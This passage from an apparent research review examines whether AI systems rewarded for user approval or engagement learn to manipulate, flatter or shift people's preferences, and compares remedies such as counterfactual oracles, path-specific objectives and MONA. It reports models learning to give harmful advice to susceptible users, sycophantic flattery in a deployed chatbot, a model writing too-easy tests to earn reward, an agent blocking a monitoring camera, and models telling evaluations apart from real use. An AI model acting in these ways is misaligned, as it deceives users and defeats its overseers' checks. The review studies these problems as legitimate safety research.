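Two other results limit what one can conclude. Selecting replies helped commercial models much less, adding only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar. Giving the system information about the person added only 0.43 points. Williams and colleagues' model gained by identifying which users would reward a harmful reply, whereas a political persuader has the same goal with everyone.

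The study also found that people retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change in their opinions a month after talking to GPT-4o. This is some evidence that influence lasts, although those conversations did not use the reward model, and an opinion about a policy is not the same as a preference for what a system does. AI systems are also becoming more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) states its main finding in its title, and a system that persuades better can earn more reward when that reward depends on people's opinions.

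### Invented users and extreme situations

Williams and colleagues simulated users with language models, and the instructions given to these models led some of them to reward terrible advice. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting a harmful choice led to a pleasant experience. The researchers accept that parts of this setup are unrealistic and say they wanted to show that the behaviour can emerge, not estimate how often it does. They add that a small minority of real users giving such feedback would be enough for it to emerge, since the model can identify them.

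That is a reasonable reply for the therapy setting, where the 2% experiment supports it. But real users may be harder to recognize than simulated ones with written profiles, and their ratings are rarer and noisier. A real service also faces other pressures, such as complaints from customers who arrive without a ticket. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were real people, but they judged anonymous answers to test questions, so neither experiment shows a model learning to target susceptible real people.

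Both experiments used small models that are now old. Williams and colleagues found a similar rise in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. They expect better training methods to make the problem worse, because a better optimizer finds high-reward behaviour more reliably. This is plausible, but their experiments did not cover the different safety training that newer models start from.

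### Sycophancy learned from text

Another objection is that chatbots flatter people because they imitate text in which people flatter one another. If so, a chatbot's sycophancy is not in itself evidence that an incentive caused it. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested when sycophancy appears by examining 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories, from early pretraining to release.

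Each version of the model received a short moral story, such as one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, along with a prewritten first verdict presented as its own. The user then disagreed or said something neutral, and the model gave a second verdict. The measure is how much more often the model dropped the first verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark. Both possible verdicts served as the first one, so the measure counts giving up a wrong answer as well as a right one.

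In most of the histories, models already yielded to pressure before post-training, the stage that includes supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model, the measure of yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 when developers added text containing instructions late in pretraining. In Apertus v1 8B, another open model, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Post-training raised the average in some histories and lowered it in others, by a median of 0.11. For OLMo-3 7B, the Instruct route of post-training made the model yield less, and the Think route made it yield more.

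This is strong evidence that preference training alone does not explain the overall level of sycophancy. But the pattern of which questions a model yields on mostly formed during post-training, and models from the same base ended up yielding on different questions. For Tülu-3 8B, using the version saved after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting the released model's pattern. Using a model that developers had trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%.

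However, the new pattern does not necessarily come from the reward for approval. On the OLMo-3 Think route, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy example answers, had already produced most of the pattern (a score of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match with the released model), and DPO raised the score only to 0.91. On the Instruct route, DPO raised the score from 0.53 to 0.92. Copying example answers therefore accounts for nearly all of the pattern on the Think route and about half on the Instruct route.

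The objection applies less to the training experiments. Wen and colleagues and Williams and colleagues each compared a model with itself before and after feedback training, so what the model had learned from text can't explain the difference. Imitation may still make the behaviour easier for training to find, since feedback can reinforce flattery that a model already sometimes produces. In the politics setting, the model often agreed with users from the start, and feedback made it agree more.

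There is also evidence that raters reward agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed preference data from the AI company Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. Optimizing against reward models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. The paper also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering.

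But preference training does not increase every kind of misleading answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared six public versions of models after supervised fine-tuning or DPO and found no significant difference in how often they faked answers, though the rate was slightly higher after supervised fine-tuning. A comparison of six versions can detect only a large difference, but the result is consistent with Huang and Cai's finding that post-training made some models, such as OLMo-3 7B Instruct, less likely to give way.

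## Evidence from deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, much as Williams and colleagues had done with simulated users. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. Cases like this raise the question of whether a system changes what people believe, want or do, and the separate question of whether it learned to do so because that raised its reward. Most field studies address only the first question, because answering the second requires access to the system's training.

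### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The update was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed three days later with more detail about the training.

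OpenAI trains its chatbots by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

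Changes that look harmless separately can together make training favor flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering answer gets a higher total score once w exceeds 1/3. Suppose w starts at 0.25 and engineers test two changes that each add 0.05. Either change alone raises w to 0.30, which leaves the candid answer ahead, but both together raise it to 0.35, which puts the flattering answer ahead.

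OpenAI began rolling out a new version of ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *New York Times* reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025). They write that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

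OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions, people liked the new model, but user approval is a poor check on a model that has learned to please users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

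Choosing which version to release is also a kind of training. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. The winner, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, copying the most successful learners favored those that influenced later conditions, even when each learner considered only its current reward. Choosing a chatbot partly by its return rate could have a similar effect, because a return visit depends on how the whole conversation affected the user, while a thumbs up covers only one reply. Picking one version from a handful is weak optimization, but a company that releases several updates a year repeats it.

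The update is fairly good evidence that a reward for approval can produce flattery in a deployed system, because the model's behaviour changed in the direction the new signal favoured. It is weaker evidence than Wen and colleagues' controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and neither of its accounts compares the update with an otherwise identical model trained without the new signal. Some of the flattery also predated the April update, since the late-March version that OpenAI restored was one of those that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called "too sycophant-y and annoying".

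It is much less clear whether the update changed its users. The update was available for only a few days, and training could have made the model give replies that users already liked without changing what they wanted. The *Times* reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are not limited to the April version, and they don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI and MIT researchers had earlier asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but it is unclear whether heavy use harmed them or distress led them to use it more.

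The pressure to please users also continued after the rollback. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, validated users less, and some complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal affects which training rewards and model versions the company chooses, though it is not itself a training reward.

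### What users notice

Li and Yin's participants rated manipulated explanations as highly as ordinary ones, but chatbot users sometimes notice flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analyzed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025 on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Some users compared ChatGPT's answers with those of other chatbots, others put forward deliberately weak ideas to see whether it would object, and one posed as a different person. Li and Yin's participants could not make such comparisons.

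Some users who noticed the flattery did not want less of it. Users who were isolated or coping with trauma often sought affirming answers for emotional support. A chatbot trained on their feedback could learn to flatter them in particular, much as Williams and colleagues' model singled out susceptible users. Noshin and colleagues do not show that ChatGPT does this, because the posts they studied describe what users thought of its answers, not how it was trained.

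The posts are also poor evidence of how common the problem is. The researchers found them by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, which largely excluded people who had noticed nothing. A rough count based on word lists found that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and 1.4% was about addiction. Users can also misremember particular versions. One recalled that GPT-4o had been objective in April and had become too agreeable after May, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the withdrawn update.

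### How Google measured changes in its users

Google has directly measured lasting changes in how people respond to search ads. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, and people who see good ones pay them more attention. The company's researchers call these effects ads blindness and ads sightedness. An ordinary A/B test can't separate this learning from the immediate effect of a change. If one group sees more ads and clicks more, the test can't show how much the extra ads have altered the group's willingness to click.

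*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate the immediate effect of a change from what users learn from it. In one method, some users get the new treatment for several months while others get the old one, and then both groups get the same treatment. Any difference that remains must come from what people learned earlier, since both groups now see the same thing. This is close to the test of lasting influence that the experiments on steering people lacked, although Google measured its users immediately after the treatment rather than weeks later.

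Waiting until the end would have left the Google team without results for months, so it added a second comparison. Each day, it gave the new treatment to a fresh random sample of people who normally got the old one. That day, the sample and the long-term group got the same treatment, but only the long-term group was used to it. The difference between the two groups showed how much the long-term group had learned so far.

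In ten studies of changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, along roughly exponential curves that shared one learning rate. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove the change. It measured quality by how relevant the ad was and how good the linked page was.

With invented numbers, suppose a page with few ads gets 10 clicks per 100 searches. A page with more ads gets 14 at first, but as people learn to ignore them the figure falls toward 9, so that after t days it is

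9 + 5e^(−t/60)

After two weeks, the page with more ads still gets about 13 clicks, compared with 10 for the page with fewer ads, so an ordinary test would show a gain of 30%. After about 14 weeks, clicks on the page with more ads fall below 10, and from then on the extra ads reduce clicks.

Google responded by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. In 2011, Google had already changed the auction that decides which ads appear, so that it gave more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked.

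This is strong evidence that a commercial system can change people's behaviour in ways that outlast the treatment and affect the company's income. The researchers discovered the effect by experiment and the company then decided how to respond, so it is not evidence that an algorithm learned to influence people. But the team also used its predictions of user learning to define the objective for optimizing the ads system, which gives value to making people more willing to click in the future. In this case the objective favored fewer and better ads, because good ads kept people clicking. It would also reward a less honest way of making people more willing to click, if the company's predictions covered it. The models left out changes to the page's design, which the researchers found much harder to predict.

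Google also measured something narrower than people's preferences, since people who stop looking at ads may have learned, correctly, that the ads are seldom useful. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes similar experiments on how LinkedIn members' behaviour changes over time when they see different ads.

### Experiments on social media feeds

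Social media feeds are closer to the systems in Russell's argument, and researchers have tested directly whether feeds change political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the default algorithm with a newest-first feed for some of the Facebook and Instagram users who had consented to take part (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). A press report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), put the number of volunteers at around 40,000.

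The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. It showed more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook it showed less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Over three months, it did not significantly change polarization on political issues, political knowledge, or affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and the other).

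*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a companion experiment that changed a single feature of the feed during the same election. It cut the share of content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. This also reduced the uncivil language they saw, but it had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes chosen in advance, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

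Results from Twitter (now X) look less reassuring. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with those a chronological timeline would have shown. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected. The ranking's measure of success therefore differed from what users said they wanted, which is one of the conditions under which a system can be rewarded for influencing people against their own aims.

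Those answers record how people felt immediately after reading particular tweets. According to the published version of the paper, it is unclear whether ranking algorithms have lasting effects on attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer test, run during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers built a tool that rearranges a person's X feed in real time without the platform's help, and used a language model to identify and move posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and hostility toward the other party. Moving these posts altered affective polarization among the 1,256 participants over ten days.

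The results on Facebook and X don't necessarily conflict. Switching to a chronological feed changed many things at once, and some of the effects may have cancelled out. For example, people saw less uncivil language on Facebook but more untrustworthy content. On X, Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post, chosen because it seemed likely to affect how people feel about the other party.

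### Why small effects don't refute an incentive

The experiment by Guess and colleagues measured whether people's attitudes changed when the ranking was removed, not whether changing them would increase a feed's reward. A null result is compatible with an incentive that the system never discovered, or one that it could act on only by influencing people in ways the survey didn't cover. A feed is rewarded for the time people spend on the platform, not for polarization itself, and time spent fell sharply without the algorithm. People may have formed a habit that the algorithm fed, or the algorithm may simply have shown them more interesting posts.

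Null results are harder to interpret because these experiments begin after people have used ranked feeds for years. Carroll and colleagues' theorem about long horizons assumes that a changed person never changes back. If ranked feeds had already shifted someone's views permanently, removing the ranking for three months would show no effect. This design is therefore least able to detect influence under the condition where the theorem makes its strongest case for an incentive.

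Surveys also miss effects that are large enough to matter to a platform. In a survey comparing two groups of 10,000 people, the standard error of the difference in average attitudes is √(2/10,000), or about 0.014 standard deviations. An effect must be about 2.8 times as large, or 0.04 standard deviations, for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. A platform that compared two groups of 50 million users could detect an effect about 70 times smaller in anything it recorded for all of them, such as clicks. A learner trained on all those clicks might find a gain that the survey would miss.

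Two further problems affect the Facebook results. First, an experiment that changes a few people's feeds leaves everyone else's alone. Milli and colleagues note in their published paper that if ranking encourages users and publishers to write more divisive posts, people with chronological feeds will still see those posts. Second, the default feed changed during the study, so part of the comparison was with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a letter to the journal *Science* in which five social scientists objected that the study did not account for temporary changes Facebook made after the election to reduce misinformation about voter fraud.

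The null results still count against part of Russell's argument. If feeds in 2020 had been making large gains by pushing people toward extremes, removing the ranking or cutting like-minded content by a third would probably have changed at least one of the attitudes the researchers measured. The experiments suggest that little of the reward came from changing political attitudes over a few months. They are much weaker evidence about changes that take years, or about influence over what people watch, buy or come back for.

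### Why visible effects don't prove an incentive

Twitter's ranking could amplify hostile posts without gaining anything from the hostility they cause. If people click on angry tweets about the other party, a system that counts only the next click will show more of them. Readers may end up disliking the other party more, but the system would choose the same tweets even if their feelings never changed. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a myopic recommender also changed users' tastes as a side effect.

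The reranking experiment on X is even further from testing an incentive, because the researchers, rather than X's algorithm, decided which posts to move. It shows that the position of hostile posts affects how people feel.

A system that had learned to change people for later reward would be more likely to give up clicks now to get more later. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did this when it showed partisan users posts from the opposing side. In a real feed, this would look like a series of posts that did worse than the available alternatives, followed by an unusual rise in engagement from the people who had seen them. Such a series could also be exploration, in which the system tries unfamiliar posts to find out what someone likes, so an investigator would have to check whether engagement rose because the system had better information about the user or because the user had changed.

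### What only the companies can compare

Outside researchers can observe a feed, rearrange it or survey its users, but they can't retrain the system behind it. Piccardi and colleagues write that social media platforms hold "sole power" to study the effects of ranking algorithms, and their tool helps outsiders study only the effects on users. Studying how the system learns requires logs of what it showed to whom, the definition of its reward, and versions of it trained on different objectives.

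| Comparison | What it can reveal | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| The feed with its usual ranking, and with a different one | Whether what people see changes them | Outsiders on some platforms, or the company |
| One system shown to accustomed users and to newcomers | Whether use has changed people, and whether the change raises the reward | The company |
| One model trained with and without a particular reward signal | Whether that signal produced the behaviour | The company |
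| One system trained to count rewards over a short and a long horizon | Whether it gives up reward now to change people for later | The company |

OpenAI has disclosed that it added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but its two accounts don't give the signal's weight or compare the model with a version trained without it. Cooperating with a company doesn't fully solve this problem, as the dispute over Facebook's emergency changes shows. Auditors could instead test a chatbot in simulated conversations, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that such tests are becoming less reliable because models now more often distinguish them from real use.

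A company could use Google's method to combine the last three comparisons. It could train one recommender on the next click and another on clicks over the following month, then show each to people who have used that recommender for months and to newcomers drawn each day from users of the ordinary feed.

| Trained on | Clicks per day from newcomers | Clicks per day from accustomed users |
|---|---|---|
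| The next click | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Clicks over the next month | 10.0 | 10.8 |

The recommender trained on a month of clicks gets fewer clicks from newcomers than the other recommender, but gains more as people become used to it. One would expect this pattern if it had learned to change its users, but the company would first have to rule out a simpler explanation, that the recommender knows more about people it has served for months. It could do so by giving both recommenders the same records about every user, so that accustomed users and newcomers differed only in what they had experienced. Click counts still wouldn't show whether accustomed users were glad of the change, so the company would also have to ask them.

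## Changing the objective to remove the incentive

Williams and colleagues tried to stop a chatbot from exploiting susceptible users by changing its training data, but they kept rewarding it for users' approval, and it learned subtler ways to earn that approval. Other researchers have changed the reward itself. A system has an incentive to influence someone only if there is a causal path from its output through that person to its reward. A designer can remove the path, so that influencing the person earns the system nothing, or keep the path and penalize the system for using it. Both changes also weaken the incentive to give useful advice, because useful advice earns reward through the same path.

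### Accuracy, with some answers hidden

Rewarding the ward tool for accuracy on old records removes its incentive to influence clinicians, because its reports cannot change outcomes that are already known. The incentive returns when the tool learns from live patients, because a report can then change the outcome used to score it. For a patient whose risk was 0.8 untreated and 0.1 treated, the tool scored better by displaying 0.53, which kept the clinician from treating.

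Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to keep learning from live cases without that incentive. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI system that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle would work like this on the ward:

1. The tool writes a report for every patient.
2. A random draw that the tool can't predict hides a small share of the reports, say one in fifty, from everyone.
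3. A computer later compares the hidden reports with what happened and scores only those. A report that someone saw earns nothing, however accurate it was.

If the report on this patient stays hidden, the clinician estimates the risk at 0.4 and waits, and the patient gets worse with probability 0.8. The tool's best report is therefore 0.8. It writes the report before the draw that decides whether the clinician sees it, so it reports 0.8 either way, and a clinician who sees the number treats the patient.

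The design disadvantages the patients whose reports stay hidden, and it slows learning. A ward with 1,000 patients a year would produce only 20 scored reports. The tool's objective must also include only the current patient's score. If it included next month's scores as well, the tool could raise its score by using the visible reports to change clinicians' habits so that the hidden cases became easier to predict.

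Even when this approach works, the tool predicts what will happen if nobody reads its forecast. Suppose a second patient has the same risks as the first, but his condition is obvious at the bedside. Without advice, the clinician puts his risk at 0.6 and treats him, so he gets worse with probability 0.1, and the tool's best report is 0.1. When she sees that report, she moves her estimate three quarters of the way toward it, to 0.225, and leaves him untreated, which raises his risk to 0.8. The tool had no incentive to mislead her, and its forecast was correct for the case it was scored on, in which nobody reads it.

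Krueger and colleagues cite a similar case from real medical records, in which a model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower predicted risk because doctors had already been treating such patients more aggressively. A hospital that used that prediction to justify treating them less aggressively would harm them. Krueger and colleagues describe a proposal to predict how a patient would fare under a specified treatment. On the ward, that would mean displaying both 0.8 and 0.1, which the clinician needs to know, but estimating both numbers takes more than a record of what happened.

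### Clicks predicted for the original reader

A feed can't learn from old records alone, because its purpose is to find posts that people will click on. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, rather than for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase its reward. The feed still has an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts that suit the user.

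Everitt and colleagues stress that the remedy depends on the model predicting the clicks of the user as she was originally, unaffected by the posts she has read since. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered individually.

For example, suppose a reader clicks on neutral posts 15% of the time and on angry posts 10% of the time at first. Each angry post she sees raises the chance that she clicks on the next one by ten percentage points.

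| Three posts in a row | Clicks predicted by a model of whole sessions | Clicks predicted post by post |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Angry | 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 |

A model of the reader trained on whole sessions has learned that anger builds over a session, so the feed can score higher by making the simulated reader angry, and it will do the same to the real reader. Scoring each post separately removes this gain.

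Everitt and colleagues support the design with a theorem but did not test it in an experiment. The theorem covers one round of training. If the company refits the model each month on clicks from the latest feed, the model learns from readers the feed has already influenced, and last month's influence affects this month's reward. If the company never refits the model, the feed keeps serving tastes that the reader may have outgrown. An optimizer can also exploit the model's errors. Dezfouli and colleagues' agents steered a model of people more successfully than they steered real people.

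### Ignoring reward that flows through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the environment delicate if designers would struggle to say what they want it to be and a system could easily do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example, because designers may have no defensible ranking of them to reward.

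Let Z be the delicate variable, a an action the system is considering, and ā a default action. Write Z_a for the value that Z takes after a, and Z_ā for the value it would take after ā. Then

ordinary objective: E[U(a, Z_a)]

path-specific objective: E[U(a, Z_ā)]

The system gets credit for every effect of a except those that come from changing Z. This training objective uses the same kind of nested counterfactual as the test for an instrumental control incentive.

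Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has mostly melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent would have to push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. If the person's position is the delicate variable, and the objective calculates the reward as if they were still on the path, the short way earns nothing even after the push. The agent therefore takes the long way.

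If the person falls into the river for some other reason, however, the agent takes the short way and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues want the agent to respond to changes that it didn't set out to cause. But the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water, because it leaves out whatever the agent could gain or lose by moving them.

They also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate but allowing the system to influence their loyalty to the site. The method needs an estimate of how interests would have developed by default. They tried three: interests stay as they were at the start, each reader's interest in their favourite topic grows slightly, or a random recommender picks the articles. Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in readers' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added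 less than 15% to the training time. The random recommender did slightly better than the other two.

Interests still drifted a good deal, because the simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive gives safety only where the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do it much harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Proving that a variable is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which only requires finding an example.

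The method also requires knowing how much of the reward came through one path, which experiments on people can't measure except for effects at a single step. To measure it, the same person would have to see the post and also develop as though she had not. Designers can instead calculate it in a simulator or make further assumptions. A company that wanted to use the method on real users would therefore have to build a good model of how posts change them, the same kind of model it would need in order to manipulate them.

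This approach has a more basic problem for the ward tool, because the tool's report affects the reward only through the clinician's belief. A post can get a click directly, by being interesting, so a feed can still learn when the objective excludes the effect of posts on users' opinions. If the clinician's belief is the delicate variable, the objective computes the reward as though she had seen a blank screen, so a report of 0.8 gets the same reward as a report of 0.1 and the tool can't learn which is better. If the designers protect only her preferences, such as how much she minds missed cases, the tool can learn again, but an inflated number can also raise the reward again.

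### Shorter horizons and swapped environments

Training a system to count only its current reward still rewards influence that works immediately, such as clickbait. It also discourages useful planning, since a tutoring program that counts only today's lesson has no incentive to teach something that makes next month's lessons easier.

Krueger and colleagues found that some learners set to count only the current reward still behaved as though later rewards mattered, especially when an outer loop copied the most successful ones. To address this, they proposed context swapping, which trains several learners in parallel copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy at every step. In their prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates gives up half a point now and makes the next round worth a point more. With swapping, another learner collects that point, so cooperators score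 lower than their rivals when the outer loop chooses which learners to copy.

In the two simple tests, this cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with plain training. With enough learners, each one goes through a copying step before it returns to the same copy. With only ten learners and copying at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping didn't work in the simulated news site. When Farquhar and colleagues ran it again alongside their own method, readers' interests drifted less at first but more by the end. Changing environments at every step slowed learning, which delayed the drift, but it eventually made the recommender more accurate, and in this simulation greater accuracy narrows readers' interests. Farquhar and colleagues add that each learner returns to the same copy after a fixed number of steps, so swapping weakens the incentive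 without removing it. The copies also become less alike during training, which the method can't handle because it was designed for identical copies.

The remedy's failure reflects the design of the simulation as much as the remedy itself. In the simple tests, unwanted behaviour appeared only when a learner was rewarded for it, so removing the reward stopped it. In the simulated news site, readers changed regardless of what the learner was rewarded for. Real feeds are probably more like the news site, since people react to what they see.

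### A price on preference change

A designer can also let the reward still depend on the system's influence on people, but subtract a penalty when people change in ways that look suspect. Carroll and colleagues did this in the simulation in which users' tastes lie on a circle. They penalized the recommender for the gap between how much the chosen items engage a user now and how much they would have engaged her after a "safe" shift in her preferences, such as the natural shift.

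If the penalty is ν points for each point of the gap, a little algebra shows what the system is maximizing:

(1 − ν) × engagement under current preferences + ν × engagement under safe preferences

When ν is 0, this is ordinary training for engagement. When ν is 1, the user's changed preferences don't affect the score, so the system gains nothing by changing them. Between 0 and 1, the system can still gain by changing them, but less than at 0.

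Carroll and colleagues judged each recommender by the sum of its scores on users' current, initial and natural preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement at the time | All three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 9.71 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%. The sum of the two scores based on safe preferences rose from slightly below zero to 10.77, or about 5.4 each. Users would have liked the recommendations roughly as much with their original preferences as they did with their current ones. The penalized recommender also came within 8% of the myopic one's engagement while changing users' preferences far less, which is a good argument for planning ahead under a penalty rather than not planning at all.

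The penalty didn't need to be large. The unpenalized recommender gained 2.21 more points of engagement than the penalized one, but with gaps that total about 16 points. Between those two policies, any penalty above roughly 0.14 per point of gap favours the penalized one. At a penalty of 0.1, the recommender would still have scored higher by shifting users. A designer therefore has to know roughly how much engagement the influence gains before setting the penalty, and a platform where it gained more would need a larger one.

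A real platform would have to estimate the gap. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer preferences, and it overestimated how much users would approve of the unpenalized recommender if judged by their original preferences. A penalty based on such an estimate is too small. The method also penalizes changes that users would welcome.

### Approval from an overseer who looks ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to recover some of the planning that a myopic system loses. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for every reward that follows it. In MONA, it earns credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how good the step looks for the future:

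ordinary credit for step t: r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_H

MONA credit for step t: r_t + the overseer's approval of step t

The overseer makes that judgement without waiting to see what the step leads to. Suppose a tutoring program's reward for each lesson is the pupil's rating. A quiz game gets 6, and a hard lesson on fractions gets 3 but makes later lessons go better. A purely myopic program picks the game. If a teacher who knows the value of fractions adds 4 points for the hard lesson and nothing for the game, the hard lesson scores 7 and the program teaches fractions.

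MONA blocks plans that earn reward only through later steps and that the overseer would not endorse. Suppose that ten shifts of bare alerts, each rated 0, would permanently change a clinician's taste and raise all her later ratings. Under MONA, the reward for each alert is 0 plus the overseer's evaluation of it, and does not include the later ratings.

The researchers tested MONA on language models and in a small simulated world. In one task, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, which made the second step's reward easy to earn. Training with MONA prevented this without anyone having to spot the trick. In the simulated world, an agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block a camera that was monitoring it, and MONA prevented that too. Writing easy tests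 is a fair analogy for influencing a person, because both lower the standard by which someone will judge later work. But the standard in this experiment was a set of tests rather than a person's preferences.

MONA doesn't stop a system from misleading someone within a single step. An overseer could approve a wrong answer on reading it, as the evaluators did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Approval also limits the system to strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. If pupils would learn fractions best by a method the teacher thinks is a waste of time, ordinary training could discover this from their later progress, but MONA would not, because it doesn't reward the system for progress that comes after the lesson.

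### Eight objectives compared

These remedies differ in whose judgement they use to score a step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options in their model of changing preferences, and calculate the best policy under each for several invented people. The table gives three of their cases: Bob, who starts in his natural state and would come to like conspiracy theories if the system showed them to him; Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate living as one; and a reader who is drawn to clickbait and then disillusioned by it.

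| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held at that step | Show theories | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Those held at the end | Show theories | Push until the last step | News |
| Initial | Those held at the start | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had by then without the system | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait |
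| Constrained real-time | Those held at that step, with no change to how preferences evolve | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic | Those held now, for one step | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

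The final-reward objective gives the most freedom to influence people, because it scores outcomes only by the preferences they end up with. The reason for using it is that people often judge better in retrospect. For Bob, it favours influence even at a horizon of one, since showing him a conspiracy theory earns 100 under his resulting preferences, while doing nothing earns 10. Carroll and colleagues see standard RLHF as similar, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

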